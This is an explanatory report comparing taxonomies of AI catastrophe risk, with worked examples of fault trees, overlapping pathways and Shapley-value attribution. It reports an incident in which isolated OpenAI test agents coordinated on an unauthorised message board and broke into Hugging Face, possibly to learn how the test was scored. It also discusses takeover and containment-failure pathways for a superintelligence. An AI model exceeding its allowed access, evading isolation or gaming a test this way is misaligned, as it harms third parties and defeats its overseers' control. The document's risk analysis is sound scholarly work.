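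Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in an unusually wide sense. They count a system as knowing the reason for its behaviour if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put it into words. A model that turns down loan applicants because of their ethnicity is therefore misaligned. A model that jokes about death, unaware that the user is at a funeral, has made a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

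Shah and colleagues' definitions also don't cover a company's leaders using its own AI system to seize power. This wouldn't be misuse or misalignment, since both require harm against the developer's intent. It wouldn't be a mistake, because the harm would be deliberate, and it wouldn't be a structural risk, because the leaders could have chosen otherwise. They acknowledge that their four areas don't cover everything. Hendrycks and colleagues do cover this case, because they count the use of AI surveillance and censorship to concentrate power as malicious use.

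In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how AI is involved into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from AI's widespread use. They say that the categories overlap. They list loss of control as a malfunction, for example, although one route they describe is someone deliberately directing an AI system to undermine human control. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which the system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many decisions. They discuss situations like passive loss of control partly under systemic risks.

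The range of systemic risks covered also changed between editions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the first edition, lists market concentration, single points of failure, environmental damage, privacy, copyright and effects on jobs among that edition's systemic risks. The 2026 edition has systemic risk sections only on jobs and human autonomy, because it concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems. The drop in the number of systemic risks listed therefore doesn't mean that the world became safer.

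| Scheme | Category | Who or what is at fault | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | A person with bad motives | Restricted access, review before publication, punishment |
| | Accident | A system, or a careless engineer | More robust and understandable systems |
| | Structure | Incentives and surroundings | Regulation, liability law, international norms |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | People who intend harm | Biosecurity, restricted access, legal liability for developers |
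| | AI race | Competition between companies or states | Safety rules, international coordination, public control |
| | Organisational risks | A weak safety culture | Audits, several layers of defence, information security |
| | Rogue AIs | The AI system | Research on keeping systems controllable |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | The user | Secure model weights, monitoring, vetted users |
| | Misalignment | The AI system | Better oversight in training, monitoring, limited access |
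| | Mistakes | A complex world that the system doesn't fully know | Testing, automatic checks on actions, gradual release |
| | Structural risks | No single agent | New norms and institutions |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | People who intend harm | Filters, limited access, ways to trace AI-made content |
| | Malfunctions | The AI system | Training on difficult cases, monitoring of agents |
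| | Systemic risks | Widespread use | General resilience, such as institutions that can respond to new threats |

Each scheme gives a different label to an incident that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Researchers at OpenAI were tidying up code when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model. The training was meant to reward helpful, uplifting text but now rewarded the opposite, and overnight the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this as an organisational accident. Under the definitions in Shah and colleagues, the model was misaligned, even though the cause was a programmer's slip, because a faulty reward is an incorrect input to training. Bengio and colleagues would call the incident a malfunction, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call it simply an accident.

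### Negligence and the word "accident"

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), objects that neither word describes the danger he expects. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, as he thinks happens by default with any unregulated technology that can do great harm to outsiders. He argues that "accident" makes the resulting disaster sound unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. He writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. One reader, Seb Farquhar, took him to mean that disasters caused by negligence lie between accident and misuse, and may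 make up most of the danger.

Much of the discussion under Krueger's post was about what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought it was "structural" that excused people, because it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that blaming developers leads people to think that developers need only be more careful, when their incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful. John Wentworth said that an industrial accident usually means a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Steven Byrnes added the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. President Carter's commission on the meltdown had "accident" in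 its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, reported that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it seems to excuse drivers.

Byrnes also argued for keeping some distinction of this kind. In his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody would have to want that, even after many corrections, so he needs a word for cases where the people who switched the system on didn't want that result. Another participant suggested "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger thought that researchers who didn't feel reckless at work would decide the warning wasn't about them. Bensinger also objected that "accident" sounds minor.

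To find out whether the dispute was only about connotations, Byrnes suggested replacing "accident" with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who ran the code didn't specifically intend. Krueger still objected, saying that the phrase assumes there is one piece of code to examine, which rules out many possible risks. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. If two countries' AI systems fought a war as ordered and everyone died in the crossfire, he would call it neither. They continued to disagree about emphasis. Byrnes regards cases in which the designers' intentions are unclear as exceptions, while Krueger thinks incentives are central to most of the danger.

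Lawyers use a finer scale, which a commenter summarised in a comment on Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. It runs from intent, through "oblique intent" (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance of harm the person should have known about), to accident (harm nobody could have been expected to foresee). Krueger uses "accident" in this sense, and most of what he fears is recklessness or negligence on this scale. The scale is useful for assigning blame but less useful for choosing a remedy, because two equally reckless companies may need different remedies if one has a bad manager and the other is under pressure from a competitor.

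### Two meanings of "structural"

Krueger's claim that most of the danger is structural is hard to test, because people use the term in two ways, which Whittlestone distinguishes. Sometimes "structural" describes a cause, when incentives lead even competent and well-meaning people to do dangerous things with AI. For example, a company might shorten its safety tests because a rival is ahead. At other times it describes a kind of outcome, when AI changes the conditions in which people live and compete, and the harm that follows may not involve an AI system directly. Examples include a nuclear war that starts because AI has made submarines easy to find, or a monopoly that forms because AI favours large companies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed both, as the effect of structure on AI and the effect of AI on structure.

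An attack can have a structural cause even if its outcome is not structural. If a company released a model too early because it was trying to keep up with a rival, and terrorists used the model to make a biological weapon, competition would be one cause of the attack. Whittlestone argues that structure is best understood as a perspective that people can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of the total is structural. Someone who says that 80% of the danger is structural and someone who says that 80% is misalignment could both be right, because the same catastrophe can count as both. It is more useful to ask how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed.

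The AI race in Hendrycks and colleagues is a cause, while the systemic risks in Bengio and colleagues, such as job losses and weaker critical thinking, are mostly outcomes. The forerunner of the latter report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), avoided some of this confusion between causes and outcomes by distinguishing risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", which contribute to several risks. Competition between developers fits that description well. Shah and colleagues use the strictest definition, under which a harm is structural only if changing only one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. Most disasters with a competitive motive behind them would fail that test, since somebody could usually have prevented them by refusing to go along.

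### A car crash and a computer break-in

In early 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared it would react too often and make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

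In the second, larger event, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks, and they were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI ran the test, so it was responsible for containing the agents.

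Neither event was a catastrophe on the scale of the forecasts, but both are real enough to show how the schemes work.

| Scheme | Uber crash | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident with structural causes | Accident, possibly with structural causes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational failure, made worse by competition | Rogue AI and organisational failure |
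| Shah and colleagues | Mistake, though it fits badly | Misalignment |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction, if the report covered driving software | Malfunction, although cyberattacks come under malicious use |

Only the first classification of the crash comes from the paper whose definitions it uses. The others are this report's applications of each paper's definitions, and some are debatable. The crash is especially hard to classify under Shah and colleagues' definitions. Nobody told the car to hurt anyone, so it wasn't misuse. The developers had turned off the brake themselves, so the software wasn't acting against their intent, which rules out misalignment. A decision to leave the brake on would probably have saved the victim, so the crash wasn't structural under their strict definition. That leaves "mistake", which they define as harm that the system didn't know it would cause. This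 category also fits poorly, because the car had detected the victim in time and its engineers had disabled the safeguard.

Whittlestone says the crash could count as an accident, because the engineers were partly incompetent, but that it also had structural causes. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe, which would make their conduct reckless on the lawyers' scale. One of the post's authors replied that "accident" was only part of the description, and now thought it clearer to say that disasters come from bad intentions, incompetence and incentives, often combined in complicated ways.

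The label matters because it affects what people try to fix. Someone who called the crash an accident and looked no further might spend money on better vision software, which wouldn't have helped. Someone who called it an organisational failure would look for an inspector with the authority to ask why the brake was off. Someone who called it structural would want a rule that every company must keep its emergency brakes on, so that no company looks worse for doing so. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* makes a related distinction between reliability and safety. A brake that stays off as its engineers intended is reliable, but the car is still unsafe.

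In the Hugging Face case, the main uncertainty is why the agents acted as they did. If they were pursuing a better score by means that OpenAI didn't want, the case resembles what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, in which a flawed specification gives a system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes. Their remedies include better training and limiting the system's access as if it were an untrustworthy insider. If the agents lacked the information to recognise that Hugging Face was outside the test, "mistake" would be a better label, and clearer instructions might have been enough to prevent it. The unauthorised message board makes this innocent explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

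Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them, so the break-in probably doesn't meet that definition and counts as a more ordinary malfunction. But the victim suffered a cyberattack, which their report discusses as a kind of malicious use. Customer identity checks would not have helped, because OpenAI was running the system itself. Whether the break-in also had a structural cause depends on why OpenAI ran the test before it could keep the agents contained. If it was hurrying to stay ahead of competitors, industry-wide rules would help, but if its staff overestimated their safeguards, an outside audit might be enough.

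### How researchers have divided the probability

In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. In one scenario, a single superintelligent system took control. In another, many AI systems gained influence and eventually escaped human control together. The remaining options were a gradual decline as AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure but wrong, a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

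Their very broad definition of the catastrophe included any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, even one in which humanity survived but used AI so poorly that it fell permanently and drastically short of its potential. On average, respondents gave the scenarios roughly equal probability. This doesn't show that each respondent found them equally likely, because five people who were each certain of a different scenario would produce the same average.

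The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers answered before chatbots came into general use and before AI agents could do much. The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues offers a newer breakdown, but only for human extinction by 2100. If we treat the concerned group's three medians as parts of a whole, which is only roughly right, intentional extinction by AI systems accounts for about 77% of that group's estimated risk and human misuse for about 3%. For the sceptics, misuse accounts for half. Neither group's answers are close to an even split. The two projects' results may differ because they asked different people, but the definition probably matters too, since war and slow decline could ruin humanity's prospects in more ways than they could kill everyone. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is newer still, but its experts rated each risk separately, so their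 answers don't show how they would divide responsibility for a single catastrophe among several causes.

### Testing a scheme

A good way to test a scheme's coverage is to try it on cases that are hard to classify. The Google DeepMind scheme has no clear place for leaders who seize power with their own company's AI, and the old division between accident and misuse has none for Byrnes's war between obedient AI systems. An "other" category would make any scheme complete, but if many cases end up there, the scheme needs another category. Anyone using a scheme for forecasts should also check its scope, because a report about general-purpose AI will leave out a driving system even if one of its categories would fit.

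Overlap between categories is a problem only for some purposes. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that gets a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, and they recommend using the precautions against both misuse and misalignment. This works well for drawing up a list of precautions, but anyone adding up probabilities would count the same catastrophe twice. One solution is to replace the single label with several facts about each case, such as whether anybody intended harm, whether the AI system acted against its developer's wishes, whether the organisation ignored a warning, and whether competition influenced the decision. The Uber crash would then be recorded as influenced by competition, whether or not people agreed to call it an accident.

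Different people should also be able to apply the scheme in the same way. Researchers can check this by giving two people the same descriptions of incidents and comparing their labels, with an allowance for agreement by chance. A common measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people classify 20 incidents and agree on 14, or 70%. If each labels 70% of the incidents as accidents, 20% as misuse and 10% as structural, they would agree on 54% by chance (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Cohen's κ is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means their agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect. A clearer definition of "accident" may solve the problem if they mostly disagree about negligence, but if they disagree about whether a system "knew" it was doing harm, they may need evidence that nobody has yet.

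Finally, labels should help people choose precautions. Two labels that always lead to the same precautions could be merged, and a label whose cases need very different precautions should probably be split. The Google DeepMind scheme lists monitoring under both misuse and misalignment, so a company can start monitoring its systems before anyone settles which label applies. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, so a measure listed as a remedy for one cause may also need to be listed as a danger under another.

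## Modelling causes that combine or build up slowly

A risk model splits a disaster into steps, which often belong under different headings, whereas calling the disaster an accident or a misuse puts all of it under one. In one version of the hospital attack, a criminal plans the break-in, an AI company has rushed its safety tests to beat a rival, and the hospitals have neglected their backups. If any one of these had gone differently, the 60 patients might have lived. A modeller has to work out how the three causes combine before estimating how much of the risk each one contributes.

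### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a disaster, called the top event, and works backwards through whatever could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an early large-scale use in a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. The definition of catastrophe determines the top event. Someone modelling SB 53 would use "more than 50 people dead or seriously injured", and their tree would be very different from one for extinction.

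Gates connect each event to the events below it. An AND gate requires all the lower events to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. Suppose the hospital deaths require a break-in AND a failure of the backups, and the break-in requires a stolen password OR a software flaw. If an attempt has a 20% chance of working through a password and a 25% chance of working through a flaw, and the two are independent, the chance of a break-in is 1 − (0.80 × 0.75), or 40%. If the backups fail a quarter of the time, 10% of attempts end in deaths. Blocking every stolen password lowers that to about 6%, because the flaw is still there, while backups that always work lower it to zero.

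Barrett and Baum (2016) applied the method to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. A superintelligence is an AI system far more intelligent than people in all respects, and their top event is a global catastrophe that such a system causes after gaining enough of an advantage to take over the world. Six conditions must all hold:

1. An AI system can, in principle, become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
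2. People build a system that can start this process.
3. Their attempts to contain it fail.
4. Their attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Under the first three conditions, the system gains control, and under the last three, it uses that control harmfully. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Someone who considers that loss of control catastrophic could delete the last three conditions. If there were a one-in-four chance that all three would hold once the system was in control, deleting them would quadruple the estimated probability of catastrophe, even if nobody had changed their mind about how AI would behave.

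The choice of gate can matter as much as the definition. Developers might try to keep an AI's goals safe by building in measures before launch, or by guiding the system while it improves itself. If either approach would be enough, the goals become unsafe only when both fail, which calls for an AND gate. If both are needed, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum didn't know which was right, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. Their text is also ambiguous about containment. They write that it fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then restate this as the system becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. If the first failure had a 50% chance and the second an independent 20% chance, an OR gate would give a 60% chance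 that containment fails, and an AND gate 10%.

Barrett and Baum also attached safety measures to particular events in the tree. For example, boards that review risky research influence whether anyone builds each type of self-improving system. They linked encouraging safety research to 30 separate points, because it might help a great deal at one and hardly at all at another. They assigned no probabilities and said doing so rigorously would take much more research.

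### From hazard to harm

Chin's 2025 paper covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and conflict between states. Chin describes each along seven dimensions and then draws a pathway from hazard to harm.

| Dimension | Question | Biological and similar weapons | Gradual loss of control | Conflict between states |
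|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Succeeds | Varies in the text, succeeds in the summary table | Varies |
| Entity | Who acts, people or AI systems? | People | Varies | Varies |
| Polarity | Does one agent act, or do many interact? | One | Many | Varies |
| Linearity | Do the steps follow in a line, or feed back on each other? | Line | Feedback | Feedback |
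| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spread to outsiders? | Stays | Stays | Spreads |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a reaction to an earlier one? | Direct | Varies in the text, direct in the summary table | Reaction |

Some entries are debatable, such as the one that classes harm from an engineered pandemic as confined to those involved, when most victims would have had nothing to do with the AI system. But the dimensions separate risks that a label like "accident" would combine. For example, environmental damage and gradual loss of control are both unintended, but Chin treats the first as a linear process and the second as the result of many interacting systems.

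The pathway for gradual loss of control begins with AI systems that are good at many tasks. Companies adopt them widely, and the systems replace people in jobs that pay a living wage. Those people then can't afford basic necessities and eventually lose their autonomy. Chin argues that measures near the start of this pathway are hard to justify because the hazard is the same ability that makes AI useful. He places most measures further along, in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's material needs. The pathway for a biological attack has useful measures at both ends. Developers can limit what a biological design tool can do, and governments can prepare for a pandemic.

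Drawing the steps also shows which ones a policy doesn't address. For example, a guaranteed income would block the step from unemployment to poverty, but it wouldn't restore people's influence if they lost it because governments no longer depended on their work or taxes.

The pathway for conflict between states is much vaguer. Its hazard is a tense international environment, which an AI race has made worse. Chin writes that almost any event could then set off the war, so a modeller can't estimate the probability of that step. He assigns no probabilities to any pathway and warns that real risks are interconnected. In his example, which involves at least two of the six risks, an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to use AI in a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons.

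### Adding numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate such risks. For misuse, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. If five gangs each attacked hospitals twice a year with the 10% success rate from the fault tree, they would cause one deadly attack and 60 deaths a year on average. If AI then doubled the number of attempts and raised the chance of finding a software flaw from 25% to 50%, the chance of success would rise to 15%, and the yearly average to three attacks and 180 deaths. Most of the increase would come from the number of attempts, which a test of the AI system's hacking skill might miss.

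The same team applied the method to real cyber risks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), building nine models of different attacks. They used threat reports and past cases to estimate the risk without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated AI's effect in one of the models, and language models simulated experts for the other eight. The AI systems of the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained the increase. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and published them partly so that critics could say which ones they reject.

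One small experiment supports the idea that critics can do this. The team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model and sent it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. But this showed only that one reviewer could spot implausible inputs. Nobody can yet check the outputs against a record of catastrophes.

The nine models also leave out many attacks. The team's lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 possible combinations, from which the team chose mostly those that had been common in the past. Jackson and colleagues report a workshop where some of the 22 experts suggested that, for this reason, many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound may be good enough for comparing two defences, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

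### When pathways overlap

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance of catastrophe by accident, 3% by misuse and 3% by misalignment. The total depends on how often the same catastrophe involves more than one of these. If they never overlap, it is 10%. If they overlap completely, so that every catastrophe involving misuse or misalignment also involves an accident, it is 4%. If they are independent, it is

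1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97) = 9.7%.

The overlap also changes what anyone gains by preventing a pathway.

| Relation between pathways | Total risk | Fall if nobody has accidents | Fall if nobody misuses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 4% | 1 point | 0 points |
| Independent | 9.7% | 3.8 points | 2.8 points |
| No overlap | 10% | 4 points | 3 points |

In the first row, preventing misuse doesn't lower the risk of catastrophe, because the accident that accompanies it would cause the catastrophe anyway. Preventing accidents lowers the risk by only one percentage point, because the other two pathways would still cause a catastrophe 3% of the time. A forecaster who reports only "4, 3 and 3" hasn't given enough information to tell which row applies.

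With figures this small, assuming independence gives nearly the same total as simple addition, but under an AND gate the assumption can be badly wrong. An attack with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5 multiplied by itself five times). But the 50% might be an average over two equally likely cases, one in which the attacker's AI system is skilled and each step works 90% of the time, and one in which it is unskilled and each step works 10% of the time. The attack then succeeds about 30% of the time, almost ten times as often, because a system that manages the first step can probably manage the rest.

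Jackson and colleagues think such links are common. An AI system that can write malicious software, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Yet they report that most current models assume independence, usually without justification. One reason is the work involved, since five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by asking for the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, an expert who knew that the first step had worked should raise their estimate for the second from 50% to 82%. They also allow a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, to appear once in the diagram with arrows to every step it affects. They expect easier attacks to attract more people, but they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

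### Where competition belongs

Competition is a shared cause of this kind, so listing it beside accident and misuse can lead to double counting. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic accident is 4% if companies race to build AI, 2% if they don't, and 1% if they race but follow better safety practice. Ending the race would remove 2 percentage points and better practice would remove 3, for a total of 5, which is more than the original risk.

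Some accidents need both haste and poor practice, so either measure would prevent them, and they are counted towards both. Shares of blame can therefore add up to more than the total. They can also add up to less. With complete overlap in the earlier table, preventing the three pathways one at a time removed 1, 0 and 0 points, a quarter of the total.

An analyst can make the shares add up by averaging each measure's effect over the two possible orders of adoption. If the two measures together would leave a risk of 0.5%, ending the race removes 2 points when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, an average of 1.25. Better practice removes 3 points when it comes first and 1.5 when it comes second, an average of 2.25. These averages, known as Shapley values, sum to the 3.5 points that the two measures remove together. They are a reasonable way to divide credit, but a government can't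 use them to predict what would happen if it adopted only one measure.

A forecaster who wrote "accident 4%, misuse 3%, misalignment 3%, race 2%" would count the race's 2 points twice, since the accident figure already includes them. It would be better to give the accident risk with and without a race, and then the probability of a race. If the accident risk is 4% with a race and 2% without one, and the probability of a race is 75%, the overall accident risk is (0.75 × 4%) + (0.25 × 2%), or 3.5%. The forecaster could do the same for misuse, since a company in a hurry may also release a model with weak safeguards.

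One exception is a war that states fight because each fears the other is about to win the AI race. Such a war could happen without any AI system failing or anyone misusing one, so it deserves its own pathway. Competition may therefore belong in the diagram twice, as an influence on accidents and misuse and as the start of a pathway to war.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Fault trees suit disasters with a recognisable last step. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that most writing on existential risk from AI has focused on them. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system abruptly causes extinction or an irreversible decline. Under her accumulative hypothesis, the outcome is the same, but it happens because many smaller harms weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't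 recover.

Her main example is a story set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", named after its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Faked images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have gone, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, people riot, and disinformation hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

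None of the MISTER harms would be an existential catastrophe alone, so a list of separate pathways could give each one a zero probability of causing one. The danger comes from how the harms interact, often in loops. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and the resistance leads to more surveillance. A fault tree has no natural way to represent a loop, and neither does a standard Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events with arrows leading to it. Modellers can work around this by giving each event a date, so that surveillance in 2030 affects resistance in 2031, which affects surveillance in 2032. But every added date needs more estimates, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works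 for diffuse harms that cascade over time.

It is unclear how much the earlier harms contribute to the collapse in this story. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is a large disturbance that might kill millions even in a healthy society. To show that accumulation matters, one would have to compare the chance that the attack causes permanent collapse in the society of 2040 with the chance that it does so in a society without the earlier harms. If the two chances were similar, the cyberattack would explain most of the risk.

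Her hypothesis also leaves out some slow catastrophes, because it requires a triggering event and a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, worried about a permanent loss of human influence with no disaster along the way. Chin's definition of gradual loss of control also includes a trigger, but his pathway from unemployment to lost autonomy has none.

### Can gradual harms be tested?

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that their effects could be permanent, because trade and travel resumed and the same connections that spread the disruption also helped distribute vaccines.

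The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it makes her account more realistic than a story about one runaway machine, and she calls for monitoring and computer simulations. But a realistic description can still be impossible to test. Her diagram of accumulating risk has no units on the time axis and allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse. Even if a society recovered well from a crisis, a supporter could say that the underlying decline was continuing. She also leaves open how to set the threshold at which social harms become critical. Without one, almost any harm from AI, such as a biased hiring program or a data leak, could count as a contribution to existential risk.

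A more precise version of the hypothesis would be more useful because evidence could show it to be wrong. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of capacity to absorb shocks, loses 5 units a year to disruption from AI and rebuilds 4. After 60 years it has 40 units left, and a shock of 50 units, which it could have survived at the start, destroys it. If it rebuilds 5 units a year, it never weakens, even as disruptions accumulate. Supporters of the hypothesis therefore need evidence that harms are outpacing repairs, not just a growing list of harms. For example, they could show that countries take longer each decade to recover from blackouts or bank failures of similar size. If recoveries became faster while AI use grew, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

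The decisive hypothesis has a similar weakness. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps that would lead to a catastrophe. It would therefore be unfair to reject only the accumulative hypothesis as speculative. But Kasirzadeh also asks researchers to give the two hypotheses equal attention. Justifying that would take some reason to think they are about equally likely, or that research on each would do about as much good, and she acknowledges that the probability of accumulative risk is especially hard to calculate.

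She also claims the accumulative view can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about harms such as discrimination and surveillance. She cites a 2023 interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he called not "existentially serious". If social harms can grow into existential ones, the two groups have less reason to see their concerns as separate. Both might support secure power grids, for instance, or a body that watches for problems spreading from one industry to another.

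This reconciliation works best when the disagreement is about cause and effect. Someone who dismissed disinformation because it couldn't end civilisation might reconsider after reading the MISTER story. It helps less when the disagreement is about values. Kasirzadeh suggests that the split arose partly because prominent writers on existential risk hold philosophical views, such as longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most), that many people working on present harms find irrelevant or objectionable. A person who opposes discriminatory software because it is unjust may not want the case against it to depend on a path to human extinction. Kasirzadeh also notes that not all social risks have existential implications. The reconciliation would provide no new reason to address the ones that don't.

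Part of the disagreement is about what "catastrophe" means. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". By this definition, a slow build-up can't be a catastrophe, though the shock that ends it might be. Someone who accepts Ord's definition could still agree with every step of the MISTER story and call the build-up before the blackouts a risk factor.

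### Checking for double counting and missing interactions

A modeller can catch many of these errors by asking the forecaster to estimate the total directly, as well as each pathway. If the pathways are 4%, 3% and 3%, the total cannot be 3%, because one pathway alone is 4%. A total of 15% means that the list omits at least 5 percentage points of risk. Barrett and Baum leave room for omissions by adding an "other" branch at many points in their tree. Murray and colleagues set the equivalent term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they may have missed some routes.

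A modeller can also check for overlap by describing one specific catastrophe and counting how many entries it would satisfy. If it satisfies more than one, the modeller must either assign it to one or estimate the overlap. When two pathways share a step, Murray and colleagues calculate that step once instead of combining the two finished totals. They also leave out any step whose failure mode appears earlier in the model.

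To find missing interactions, the modeller can ask of each pair of entries whether one would make the other more or less likely. Chin's six risks form 15 pairs, which one person could check in an afternoon. The 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues form 276, so it would make sense to start with entries that might influence many others, such as competition. Some links lower the risk. For example, a small disaster might frighten governments into preventing a large one. An entry that mostly changes the odds of other entries and seldom causes harm directly probably belongs in the model as a shared cause.

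When no one can measure how strongly causes interact, the modeller can run the calculation with a weak interaction and then with a strong one. Jackson and colleagues point out that models may give different estimates of harm and still rank the same defences in the same order. If better backups rank above password checks under every plausible assumption, a hospital can buy the backups without waiting for an exact figure. If the order changes with the assumptions, finding out how strong the interaction is would be more useful than refining the other estimates.

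## Comparing safety measures across causes

Two safety measures could change the total risk by the same amount and still leave people facing very different dangers, so a single total can hide trade-offs. The following example uses invented numbers to show this. It assumes that every possible catastrophe has exactly one of three causes: accident (including misaligned AI), misuse, or a race between states. To avoid counting competition twice, "race" covers only disasters that rivalry causes directly, such as a war.

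Under measure A, each government licenses a few developers and bans everyone else from building the most powerful models. This leaves fewer careless companies and fewer places for criminals to get a model, but rival states come to see the licensed companies as weapons programmes and hurry to match them. Under measure B, developers publish their models' weights. Outside researchers find faults sooner and no state can get far ahead, but anyone can remove the safeguards. The table gives each measure's effect multipliers, the factors by which it changes the risk from each cause.

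| Cause | Risk now | Multiplier, A | Risk under A | Multiplier, B | Risk under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 4% | 3/4 | 3% | 1/2 | 2% |
| Misuse | 3% | 1/3 | 1% | 5/3 | 5% |
| Race | 3% | 5/3 | 5% | 2/3 | 2% |
| Total | 10% | | 9% | | 9% |

Licensing and open release leave similar total risk, but a minister would have to prepare for a different disaster under each. With licensing, more than half of the remaining risk comes from the race, whereas with open release more than half comes from misuse.

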